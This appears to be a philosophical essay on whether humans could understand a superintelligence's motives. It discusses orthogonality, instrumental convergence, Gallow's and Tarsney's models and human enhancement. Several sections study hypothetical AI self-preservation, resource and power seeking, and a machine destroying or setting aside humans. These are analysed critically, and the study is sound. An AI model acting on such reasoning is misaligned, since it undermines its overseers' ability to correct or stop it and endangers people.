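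Davidson also gives a reason to be wary of the idea of Roden's successors, who no longer have desires that a sentence can express. He imagines himself as a Minister of Scientific Language who tells people to talk about physiological states instead of emotions and intentions. They obey, but for all the minister knows, the new phrases play exactly the same role as the old ones. Similarly, a successor might announce that it had replaced its desires with something better, and we might find that it still had desires under another name.

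The obvious objection is that Davidson has told us only what we could judge to be thought, and a mind might have thoughts we could never recognise. Nagel's people with a mental age of nine could use the same argument to show that topologists are only making noises. Davidson knows that he can't just define a language as something we can translate. He argues that we can't make sense of an untranslatable language because we have no grasp of truth apart from translation. We know that the sentence "Snow is white" is true just when snow is white. To say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to translate it, and we couldn't do that with an untranslatable one. So he thinks we don't really understand the idea of a set of beliefs that are largely true but that nobody could translate. Yet we seem to understand it well enough when we think about children who can't follow topology.

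Even if Davidson is right, we might fail to translate a successor's motives. He allows that translation can fail in places, provided that it mostly succeeds. A successor might agree with us about snow, copper, the orbit of Mars and millions of other things, and still have one desire that we couldn't put into words. If that desire was its final goal, we could understand most of what it thought without knowing its motives.

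Charity is also riskier with desires than with beliefs. The world keeps our beliefs about the position of a mast roughly in agreement, but nothing so obvious does this for our desires. Conitzer's ants took this risk when they charitably assumed that the humans who killed anteaters were trying to protect the ants.

We might also be unable to interpret a successor at all. Davidson would say that we then had no grounds for crediting it with beliefs or desires. It might still cover half the planet with buildings, and we would want to know what it would do next.

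### Goals as patterns in what a system does

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) looks for goals in behaviour, so his approach might work even for a successor we couldn't talk to. He describes taking the "intentional stance" towards something, which means treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. We do this with each other all the time. If you throw a brick at someone, you expect them to duck, and you could never have worked this out by tracing the light to their eyes and the signals along their nerves. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do.

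He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. His examples are pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, each showing five black bars with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots have been changed, it takes fewer bits to describe each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and to list the exceptions. In the picture with the most random changes, nobody can see the bars, and mentioning them saves nothing because there are so many exceptions.

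Dennett then applies this to an agent of sorts in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next moment. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off. Under these rules, someone could build a universal computer out of cells, and so one that plays chess against itself. A self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells, and if each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

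Someone who knew only the rules governing the cells could predict this huge arrangement perfectly, but they would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of moments to get to the next chess move. If they realised that the arrangement was playing chess, they could predict the move with far less work by asking what a good move would be, though they would sometimes be wrong.

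If successors are like this, we could identify their goals and roughly predict what they would do. The predictions might be quite loose, since Dennett says that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. But being able to identify the goals wouldn't make them intelligible, because an observer could discover that one cloud of dots was trying to checkmate another without having any idea why anyone would want to.

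But a pattern can be real even if we can't see it. By Dennett's definition, a pattern exists if there is a shorter description of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He notes that if we wrote out one of the noisier pictures in hexadecimal (base 16), we would have great difficulty telling it from a random series, and that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we can't. He does say that an "indiscernible pattern" sounds like a contradiction, because a pattern is by definition something that can be recognised. But a pattern in a successor's behaviour could meet that definition even if only another successor were able to recognise it.

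The person watching the Game of Life also needed to know about chess. Dennett admits that the dots would probably mean nothing to anyone who had no idea that such a thing could exist. Someone who had never heard of chess would have to invent it from the pattern of dots. If a successor's goal involved things we can't represent, treating it as an agent would lead us to look for a goal but wouldn't help us identify the right one.

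We might still find part of the pattern in a successor's behavior. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot in a series will be. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right. We might be in Jones's position with a successor. We might say that it wanted electricity and predict most of its behavior correctly, while a cleverer observer could see what the electricity was for. If Dennett is right, we wouldn't exactly be mistaken, but we would be unprepared when the successor did something other than seek more electricity.

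### If there is no human essence

Roden thinks it is a mistake to call any mind uninterpretable by humans in principle. He argues that a mind could be so only if the inability to understand it were part of the human essence, something no human could lack. He rejects essences because they seem to play no role in our best scientific explanations. For example, one influential account in biology distinguishes species by whether their populations can interbreed, and some philosophers conclude that a species is more like a single scattered individual than a type with a fixed definition. If nothing about humans is essential, Roden says, there is no definite set of things that humans can't interpret, so no successor could belong to it.

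But a limit can be real without being essential to human nature. Nobody can hold their breath for a day, though surgery might someday change that. Surgery might also someday enable people to understand a superintelligence, but the opacity position is about people who have ample time and evidence and the brains humans have now.

Roden concedes most of this. He accepts that people might try and fail to understand a successor's thoughts or motives, and that its thinking might be incomprehensible to anyone "not altered to an equivalent degree". So his argument doesn't show that people as they are could understand a successor in any of the three senses, but it does give a reason not to treat a failure as permanent.

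He also suggests that it might end if the technology that created the successors also created go-betweens who could think both in our way and in theirs. He mentions Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which "applied theologians" study godlike minds from observatories at the edge of the galaxy, and thinks the study of such minds might become a real subject.

### Whether reasoning leads to the same aims

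We could be fairly sure of understanding a successor's motives if we knew that reasoning leads all intelligent beings to want much the same things. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, presents this question as a dispute between followers of David Hume and followers of Immanuel Kant. Humeans hold that beliefs have to fit the world but that desires are beyond rational criticism. In their view, learning more may show you how to get what you want but shouldn't change what that is. Kantians, according to the essay, hold that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

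A reader disputes both halves of this in a comment. According to the reader, Hume thought facts could change some desires, since a man who wants to drink what he thinks is a glass of gin will stop wanting to when he learns it is petrol. The reader adds that Kant's moral law is purely formal, so it doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. The reader has a point about Kant, because if reason only limits how we may pursue our aims, two perfectly rational beings could have quite different ones. But a Humean can reply that the man's final goal was a pleasant drink all along.

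The essay describes one way convergence might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because it helps with nearly any goal. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and this knowledge might change the desires of any rational being that had it. The essay warns that such a purpose might have no place for humans, and that even a superintelligence built to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside.

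This kind of convergence might not make successors easier to understand. If every superintelligence came to serve a purpose that only a superintelligence could discover, they would understand each other, but humans would not understand them. Convergence makes their motives intelligible to us only if we can also grasp the reasons that produce it. A Kantian will say that we can, because reason is the same in everyone who has it, but the opacity position denies this. The essay also notes that convergence would apply only to agents that reason about their goals, and that a machine might be extremely good at achieving its goals without reasoning about them.

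Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming a cosmic purpose. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a machine's goal, even one as simple as making paperclips. We would have to decide whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. We couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

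Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal by using coherence, which means making its goals, beliefs and plans fit together while leaving all of them open to revision. He is replying to what he calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Coherence is definite enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal. Humans seem to learn final goals in a similar way. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we think that his values have changed and also that he has learned something.

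Next, Petersen argues that a coherent agent has to take account of its future selves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Bostrom thinks such a man could still be highly intelligent, because he might be excellent at getting what he wants. But Sharon Street, another philosopher, imagined a woman with the same indifference, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Hortense, who has to plan against her own future self, is barely a single agent.

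For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there may be no sharp line between a later self and a descendant. Petersen thinks there would be no sharp line between the machine's earlier selves and its designers either. The machine would see that its designers had given it a goal, just as it gives goals to its own later versions. It would ask why they wanted paperclips, and the answer is that paperclips are useful. But the designers' goals depend on other people's in the same way, so the machine would eventually try to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing this is what ethical reasoning is.

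If Petersen is right, a successor's motives would be intelligible because it would have worked them out from ours. But a Humean can accept that a machine needs coherent goals and deny that those goals have to include anyone else's. The philosopher Allan Gibbard observed that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, which is why his argument needs the machine to draw on its designers' goals.

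That step seems the weakest. A machine that wants paperclips has a good reason to make sure its later versions want them too, since there will then be more paperclips. It has no similar reason to serve whoever came before it. A woman can know that her parents hoped she would stay in their church and still leave it without being incoherent. Petersen could say that the machine is still finding out what its goal is, so its designers' intentions are evidence it can't ignore. This is plausible at that stage, but it doesn't explain why the machine would keep consulting those intentions once its goal was definite enough to pursue.

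Petersen makes an exception for goals too simple to need learning. If someone specified a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, a machine might become superintelligent while wanting only to make more of them. He says we would then be in serious trouble. Such a goal would be the easiest to identify, because its designers would have written it down, but it would still be unintelligible. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis will expect goals like this to be possible at any level of intelligence. Petersen himself gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several claims all to be true.

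### What a smarter mind could tell us

If we couldn't work out a successor's goals, it might explain them to us. Understanding an idea usually takes less intelligence than coming up with it, and students can learn in an afternoon what somebody spent years discovering. Yampolskiy accepts this difference, and has proposed measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to develop it and the minimum needed to understand it. But he thinks both could be far above the cleverest human's intelligence. He adapts a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's to say that if a superintelligence explained itself, we wouldn't understand it.

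One contributor to the online discussion of Deutsch compares a successor to an adult visiting their own kindergarten class. The adult couldn't usefully tell the child what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for the physics of semiconductors. They could teach the child to manipulate some of the symbols correctly, but the child wouldn't know why anyone did this and might not notice forgetting it.

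Successors might explain the cleverest among them to us in stages, but we could check only the first stage. If each generation is only a little cleverer than the last, each might explain the next to the one before, until the explanation reached us. Davidson considers a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian. The same doubt would arise at every stage in a long chain of successors.

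All of this assumes that the successor is honest, but even an honest explanation would probably have to be simplified for us to follow it, as almost any explanation for a child is. Simplifications can be very good. Dennett points out that engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, because the calculations are easier and the errors rarely matter. But engineers know when the errors do matter, because physicists can compare Newton's theory with Einstein's. If a successor gave us a similarly simplified account of its motives, we would have no fuller account to compare it with. We could check whether it fitted what the successor had done so far, and it might fit very well. But to find out where it stopped being true, we would have to ask the successor, and we might not be able to follow the answer.

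## The case that goals can be known even when actions cannot be predicted

Yudkowsky and Bostrom think we might know what a successor wants without relying on its own account of its motives. They don't expect reasoning to lead it to sensible goals. In their view, a superintelligence could devote itself to something no human would find worthwhile, and we could still correctly identify that goal, even though we couldn't understand its appeal or predict most of the system's actions.

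### Strange goals in a large space of minds

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asks us to imagine a space of all possible minds, with human minds in one small, tight cluster. The personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we are used to comparing humans with other humans. If their brains lay side by side, you might not be able to tell which was whose. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes a similar image from Yudkowsky, of a map with a tiny circle for humans inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. The rest of the map is for all other possible minds.

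Yudkowsky thinks people overlook minds unlike their own because they mistake their own reactions for facts about the world. His example is an old science-fiction magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom wouldn't be surprised if a real alien cared about food, injury or its young, because it would have evolved. An AI needn't care about any of these. It might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate digits of pi for ever, and Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

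This shows how many kinds of mind are possible, but not which ones we are likely to get. Successors won't be a random sample of possible minds, because people will build, train or copy at least the first of them. Defenders of inheritance expect these first successors to be quite similar to human minds.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, and this might take some intelligence. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He says "in principle" because the thesis is about which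 agents are possible, and some of them might be very hard to build.

Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" to avoid a dispute with philosophers, such as Kantians, who may say that a fully rational mind couldn't want only paperclips. He can agree, and reply that a mind might fall short of full rationality and still be superb at getting paperclips. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who understood them, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. This reply makes his thesis hard to refute but weaker than it sounds, because it leaves open the possibility that most ways of becoming extremely intelligent would also bring that faculty.

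The orthogonality thesis also does not imply that humans could state a successor's goals. If high intelligence can go with more or less any goal, it can presumably go with goals that no human could represent. Gallow accepts this when he explains the thesis, and says that a superintelligence "might want something too cognitively alien to be described in English". Bostrom himself allows for a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to our beliefs and desires, which is close to what Roden imagines. Anyone who thinks we could know a successor's goals therefore needs an argument beyond the orthogonality thesis.

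### Predicting the result without the moves

The usual argument starts from chess. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves but knew it would try to win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets better, we become less confident about what it will do and more confident about the outcome.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, shows how confident we can be about the end. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the stronger player's expected score is

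1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With equal ratings, the formula gives 0.5. With an advantage of 400 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with 800 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. You could use the formula without knowing how a knight moves, but you couldn't use it to predict which of White's twenty legal first moves the stronger player will choose.

You can predict that Deep Blue will beat you without basing that on even a vague prediction of its moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue, facing the same kind of position, picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are therefore the same for both players at every turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

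Suppose that at each turn you give a total probability of 10 per cent to moves that look like blunders to you, because you know that Deep Blue sometimes sees things you miss. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your probabilities, will play such a move about one turn in ten. Its chance of getting through a forty-move game without one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, and most of these moves will be real blunders that help you. If your forecast is good, Deep Blue will play moves that look like blunders just as often. But when it gives away a bishop for no reason you can see, you should start to worry, because it has probably seen something you missed.

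The difference is that you think Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are good, and you can't work that out yourself. If you could follow every line of play to its end, you would know what Deep Blue would do. Arbital notes that the uncertainty may disappear in a simple enough game. Most adults already know the best way to play noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence couldn't play it better than they do.

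But we know Deep Blue's goal only because somebody told us. Suppose you played a much stronger program without being told its goal. It might be trying to win, to lose as fast as possible, or to finish with both its knights in the corners. It would probably succeed, but you wouldn't know which result to expect. The Elo formula would be useless, because it applies only when both players are trying to win.

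The example shows that great intelligence makes outcomes easier to predict if we already know the goal, but not that we can discover a goal we don't know. Arbital suggests finding a short description of what the agent's past actions have led to, and guessing that this is what it wants. How well that would work depends on how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about its goals. Bostrom hopes we could know something about a superintelligence's goals even before it had done anything.

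### Three ways of knowing in advance

Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. The first is through its design. If its designers can give it a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. We might even predict this before the machine existed, if we knew who would build it and what they would want it to do. Deep Blue, which was designed to win at chess, is an example. Greater intelligence would only make such a machine better at pursuing its goal.

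This assumes that designers will know how to give a machine the goal they intend, and that the goal will stay the same as the machine changes. Bostrom warns that even if we knew how to make a machine intelligent, we might find it hard to give it a particular goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes this problem from that of confirming, before anyone uses a system, that its designers have succeeded, though he thinks it is unclear how hard either will be. If each machine designs the next, as Good expected, we could infer the tenth machine's goals from its design only if we knew the ninth machine's goals and knew that it was competent.

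The second way is through inheritance. A superintelligence that began as a copy of someone's brain might have that person's motives and keep some of them as it became more intelligent. Bostrom cautions that the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt the person's values.

The third way requires no knowledge of where the superintelligence came from. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so we might expect a superintelligence to want them whatever else it wants. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It assumes that the superintelligence has final goals, that it is good at seeing what would help to achieve them, and that much the same things would help in most cases. He thinks such predictions become more useful as intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to overlook something that would help it. If he is right, a larger capability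 gap would make some of a mind's motives easier to know, contrary to what the opacity position suggests. But these motives would all be instrumental goals, and the machine's final goal might still be anything.

### What almost any agent would want

Bostrom's simplest example is survival. An agent that wants something to happen in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists, so it might avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own life. For similar reasons, he expects most superintelligences to keep their final goals, improve their own thinking, and seek better technology and more resources. He doesn't think they would feel any urge to do these things. Most people, whatever their goals, file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

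Even a modest goal can give a machine reason to keep using more resources. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can recount them to check for mistakes, then build better instruments to check that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine has nothing else to do and loses nothing by using resources, it has no reason to stop. Similarly, a machine whose goals concern only one planet could use the resources of other planets to defend it.

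Bostrom also describes cases where the usual reasons fail. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever itself. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent that arrives late may find that its rivals already have all the resources. Even when the thesis holds, it predicts only that an agent will pursue certain things, not how it will get them. A superintelligence might get its electricity by a method no human physicist has thought of.

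### Gallow's test

Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from saying that something would be useful to an agent to saying that the agent will probably pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his own ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he might well fail. To know whether an agent will seek resources, we need to know what it would have to give up, and that depends on what it wants. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping on the way to develop advanced technology would be irrational.

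Gallow then tests the thesis with a mathematical model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, and represents our ignorance of her goals by treating her desires as randomly chosen. A function *D* assigns to each complete way the world could go, *W*, from the beginning of time to the end, a number *D*(*W*) that measures how well *W* would satisfy her. Before we know anything about Sia, our expectation of this number is the same for every world, and the number is as likely to be above that expectation by any given amount as below it. Gallow also assumes that her desires about different worlds are independent, so we learn nothing about how much she would like one world from how much she would like another.

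Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. For an act *A*, this is the sum over all worlds of *D*(*W*) × *P*_A(*W*), where *P*_A(*W*) is the probability that *W* will come about if she does *A*. Gallow counts an act as convergent if the probability that she will choose it from *n* options is more than 1/*n*. This is a very low bar, since with ten options a probability of 11 per cent would be enough.

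He first proves that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But if she has more than two options, some may be more likely than others to be her favourite. He then assumes that her desires follow a normal distribution, which makes her more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The spread of the possible expected utilities of *A* is proportional to √Σ*P*_A(*W*)², which is 1 if Sia is certain which world will result. If four worlds are equally likely to result, it is √(4 × 1/16), or ½. An act with four possible results will usually have some that she likes and some that she doesn't, so it is less often her best option, and also less often her worst. In one of his examples, three acts leave different amounts to chance, and she chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

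Gallow also finds that Sia tends to prefer acts that give her more choices later. Suppose somebody offers her a different prize each day, and the game ends when she accepts one. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, she will turn down the first one four times out of five. Third, he finds that she tends to keep the desires she already has, which matters for whether a mind's goals would survive as it became more intelligent.

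These tendencies are quite different from most of what Bostrom predicts. Gallow shows that someone who wants to have more choices need not want to stay alive. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she gets the same two options again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so she is much more likely to play than not. Gallow found no general tendency to seek technology, resources or greater intelligence, and he concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

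### Whether the model leaves out the acts that matter

One reader of Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, commented that none of his models included anything like the acts on Bostrom's list. People improve their technology to be in a better position later, and the reader thought the proof about pairs of acts couldn't account for this. Gallow answered that his proof covered every decision Sia could face, including those that unfold over time. If she chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The reader accepted this but said it answered the wrong question. Almost all of the plans that come out best might begin with improving technology, even if none of them is more likely than not to beat a given rival.

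The reader seems to be right. Suppose Sia wants to end up on one of a hundred islands, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. She can swim to five of them, but has to build a boat to reach the other 95. If you pick one island from each group, she is as likely to prefer the near one as the far one, just as Gallow proved. But 95 times out of 100, her best plan begins with building a boat.

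In this example, though, Sia cares only about which island she reaches. In Gallow's model she might care just as much about how she gets there. If there are nineteen ways to swim to each near island and one way to sail to each far one, she has 95 plans that involve swimming and 95 that involve a boat. If how much she likes one swim is also independent of how much she likes another swim to the same island, each of the 190 plans is equally likely to be her favourite, and the chance that she will build a boat falls from 95 per cent to 50 per cent.

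The disagreement depends largely on whether desires about similar worlds should be independent. Other readers objected to assuming independence because we would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural way to represent complete ignorance, and asked his critics to propose a better one. He also has a good reason for letting Sia care about her means, since a machine that loves calculating pi might not want to take time off to acquire resources.

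But if Sia's desires were typical of Gallow's model, we couldn't state them, because they would consist of a separate, unrelated number for every possible history of the universe. A goal that fits into a sentence, like making as many paperclips as possible, doesn't depend on nearly all the differences between histories. People who expect a successor's goals to be statable therefore have a reason to reject the model's assumption that these numbers are independent. Convergence seems more likely for statable goals, though the example of the machine fetching the milk shows that it isn't certain.

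Another reader thought that it makes no sense to talk about what most possible goals have in common, because probabilities assigned to goals are arbitrary unless they reflect how likely our actual training methods are to produce those goals. If that is right, the third way of predicting motives depends on knowing something about how successors will be made before we can say what almost all of them will want.

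### How much is enough

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that when we say an act promotes a goal, we should always compare it with another act. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given *A* than given *B*. We can't always use doing nothing as the comparison, because doing nothing can itself promote a goal. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

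Some alarming claims about motives are less alarming once we consider which options are being compared. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he probably has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but we have no reason to fear him unless we expect him to face that choice. Similarly, acquiring an extreme amount of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but a superintelligence will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin thinks it would be frightening if nearly any goal favoured an extreme amount over a moderate one, but that this is false. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, for example, a million dollars is no better than one.

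Bostrom could reply that a million dollars might help a little, in case the price has gone up, just as the machine with 32 paperclips can always check them again. But the improvement would be tiny, and even a small drawback would outweigh it. Sharadin argues in a companion paper that even if almost all agents have reasons to do such dangerous things, these reasons are probably very weak.

Gallow and Sharadin mainly attack the argument that a superintelligence would be likely to destroy us, and we could know something about a successor's motives even if that argument failed. If nearly every successor would rather have some electricity than none, then we know one thing it will want, even if it will be content with very little. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that neither informal arguments nor mathematical theorems have established a version of the instrumental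 convergence thesis strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will seek power over us. A weaker version might still help us predict what a successor will want.

Tarsney defends a version of the thesis about power, but limits how much he claims it can predict. Like Gallow, he gives the agent random goals, but his agent cares only about final outcomes. If one option leaves open every outcome that another does, and others too, then no final goal could make the second option better. Most choices aren't like this. Suppose a successor could take control of either a shipping company or a television network. Each would let it do things that the other wouldn't, and we can't say which would give it more power until we know what it wants. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every set of options. He thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting agents with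 a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would leave open almost every outcome that any other option could.

The most powerful successors might then have the most predictable instrumental goals. But the more final goals an instrumental goal serves, the less we can infer from it about which of them an agent has. A machine that wanted digits of pi and a machine that wanted to cure every disease might both start by building power stations. Bostrom points out that the first machine might also treat people well, if cooperating with them was the best way to get more digits. It would stop as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying people. Someone who knew its final goal could have predicted this change, but not someone who knew only that it wanted electricity.

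## The case that successors would inherit recognisable motives

Knowing where a successor came from might help us understand its motives beyond basic needs such as electricity. Defenders of inheritance expect a mind that descends from humans to start with human motives and keep enough of them for us to recognise. One version of this view is Bostrom's hope of predicting a superintelligence's motives from the brain it began as. There are two kinds of descent, and they give quite different grounds for expecting human motives. An enhanced or uploaded person would have begun as an ordinary human, whereas a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from human writing.

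### People who become their own successors

When Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his NASA paper, imagined our most extravagant hopes coming true, he began with humans becoming their own successors. They would know their roots, and he hoped this would soften whatever injustice followed. Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) argues in detail that someone could go through such a change and still be the same person. Bostrom calls a being posthuman if its capacity for health, thought or emotion goes far beyond what any human could reach without new technology. (Someone who merely stayed healthy for 500 years would count, so not every posthuman is a successor.)

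Bostrom asks you to imagine being gradually enhanced. A sore knee gets better, you concentrate more easily, and you hear structure in music that you used to miss. You still enjoy gossip magazines but get more out of Proust. You take up the saxophone instead of watching four hours of television a day, and you find new friends who would rather discuss political prisoners than football. A talented human could do all of this. By your 170th birthday, though, you have invented new kinds of art, and you speak a descendant of English that can express thoughts no unenhanced human could have. You still listen to music and help people in trouble. Bostrom admits that at about this point we can no longer picture such a life.

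Bostrom argues that you could become posthuman and still be you. He contrasts this with the case of Joe Bloggs, who might envy Joseph Haydn's life. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to give up his own memories, goals and personality, so he would no longer exist to enjoy the result. But a person could become posthuman without giving up any of these. Bostrom thinks the case is strongest if the change meets seven conditions. It adds abilities without removing any, it happens gradually, and the person freely chooses each step. They can still use their old abilities now and then. They keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and the change fits the story they tell about their life. Most of their projects would survive too, since greater abilities usually make a commitment easier to keep. Bostrom's exception is a husband whose wife wants above all that he not become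 posthuman.

He also points out that every adult has already changed about this much. If we count an adult as the same person as the child they were, we should count a posthuman as the same person as the adult they were. If we don't, losing one's identity in this sense can't be so terrible, because nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune.

This is a better argument about whether to become posthuman than about what a posthuman would want. Bostrom makes the survival of many basic desires one of his conditions, but doesn't show that it would be met. Gradual enhancement doesn't guarantee it either. If each enhancement left 95 per cent of a person's motives unchanged, and lost motives never returned, hardly anyone would notice a single step. After fifty steps, though, the person would have only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of their original motives. Real motives can't be counted this way, and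 the basic ones may be much harder to lose than the rest, as Bostrom's argument requires.

Vinge thinks that anyone who wants to live for ever has to keep growing, because a mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. He asks what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough could have with the soul it used to be. In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said that his dream was to be much smarter and live for ever, but that defining this precisely might make it sound like many people's idea of hell.

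Vinge doesn't answer his own question, but he says the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. This suggests that the original's motives would still be part of it. But an adult may also be everything the child was, and feel nothing for the stuffed rabbit they once couldn't sleep without.

In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), the sociologist James Hughes, who supports enhancement, asks whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to deliberately remove all their sympathy for mere humans. He thinks we will have to limit what people may turn themselves into to ensure that our descendants can still feel solidarity. If so, whether enhanced people inherit this motive will depend partly on what the law allows.

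### Whether human concerns need human abilities

The letters from Hughes and Bostrom were replies to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who went on to argue in *Humanity's End* (2010) that we should reject any enhancement that takes us far beyond present human abilities. Agar defends what he calls species-relativism, which John Danaher's *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) explains as the view that experiences which members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. In a *Book review* of *Humanity's End*, Bronstein (2010) says that Bostrom expects posthumans to still enjoy quantum physics and chess, and that Agar wonders what basis he has for this. Bronstein thinks Agar is right. Chimpanzees are close relatives of ours, but few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair or using sticks to get ants out of logs.

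We can understand why chimpanzees enjoy eating ants and grooming each other, even if we don't share these pleasures, because ants are food and grooming maintains friendships. But we are the cleverer species in that comparison. A better test of whether we could understand superintelligent successors is whether chimpanzees could understand why humans play chess.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, suggests how enhancement could change someone's motives without anyone intending it. Many of the things that matter most to us depend on our having human-level abilities. People care about Jane Austen's novels for their insight into human beings, and they love their families in distinctively human ways. Someone who could understand a person's whole character at a glance might have nothing left to learn from Austen, and so lose interest in reading her.

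Memory might not connect an enhanced person to their earlier self either. Agar thinks that we reconstruct our past with whatever mental resources we have now, so a greatly enhanced person might look back on their earlier life and find no significance in it. Vinge's fellow-feeling could disappear in this way. Danaher replies in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) that the change could be gradual, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. Agar answers that dementia is worth resisting even when it comes on slowly. This is a good answer to whether we should accept the change, but gradual change might still make the result easier to understand, because friends who changed at the same rate could watch each new motive grow out of an old one, while friends who stayed the same would have to rely on being told.

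The enhanced person might not be able to tell them much. Agar defines an adult as someone who can make final plans for their own life, whereas a child's plans are provisional because the adult will know better. On this view, anyone expecting a radical enhancement should treat their present aims as a child's. If they keep wanting further enhancements, they may never reach adulthood. Danaher objects that Agar's definition counts against enhancement from the start. Still, someone halfway through a series of enhancements might have no idea what they would want at the end of it.

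In his 2007 letter, Bostrom claims that some of our own values may be ones we can't grasp until we become posthuman. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you, roughly, if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A child has trouble seeing why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and Bostrom thinks we may all be in the same position with emotions that our brains can't yet produce. This helps his case for enhancement but seems to weaken the case for inheritance, because a successor could have a motive that was ours by Lewis's definition and we still wouldn't see the point of it.

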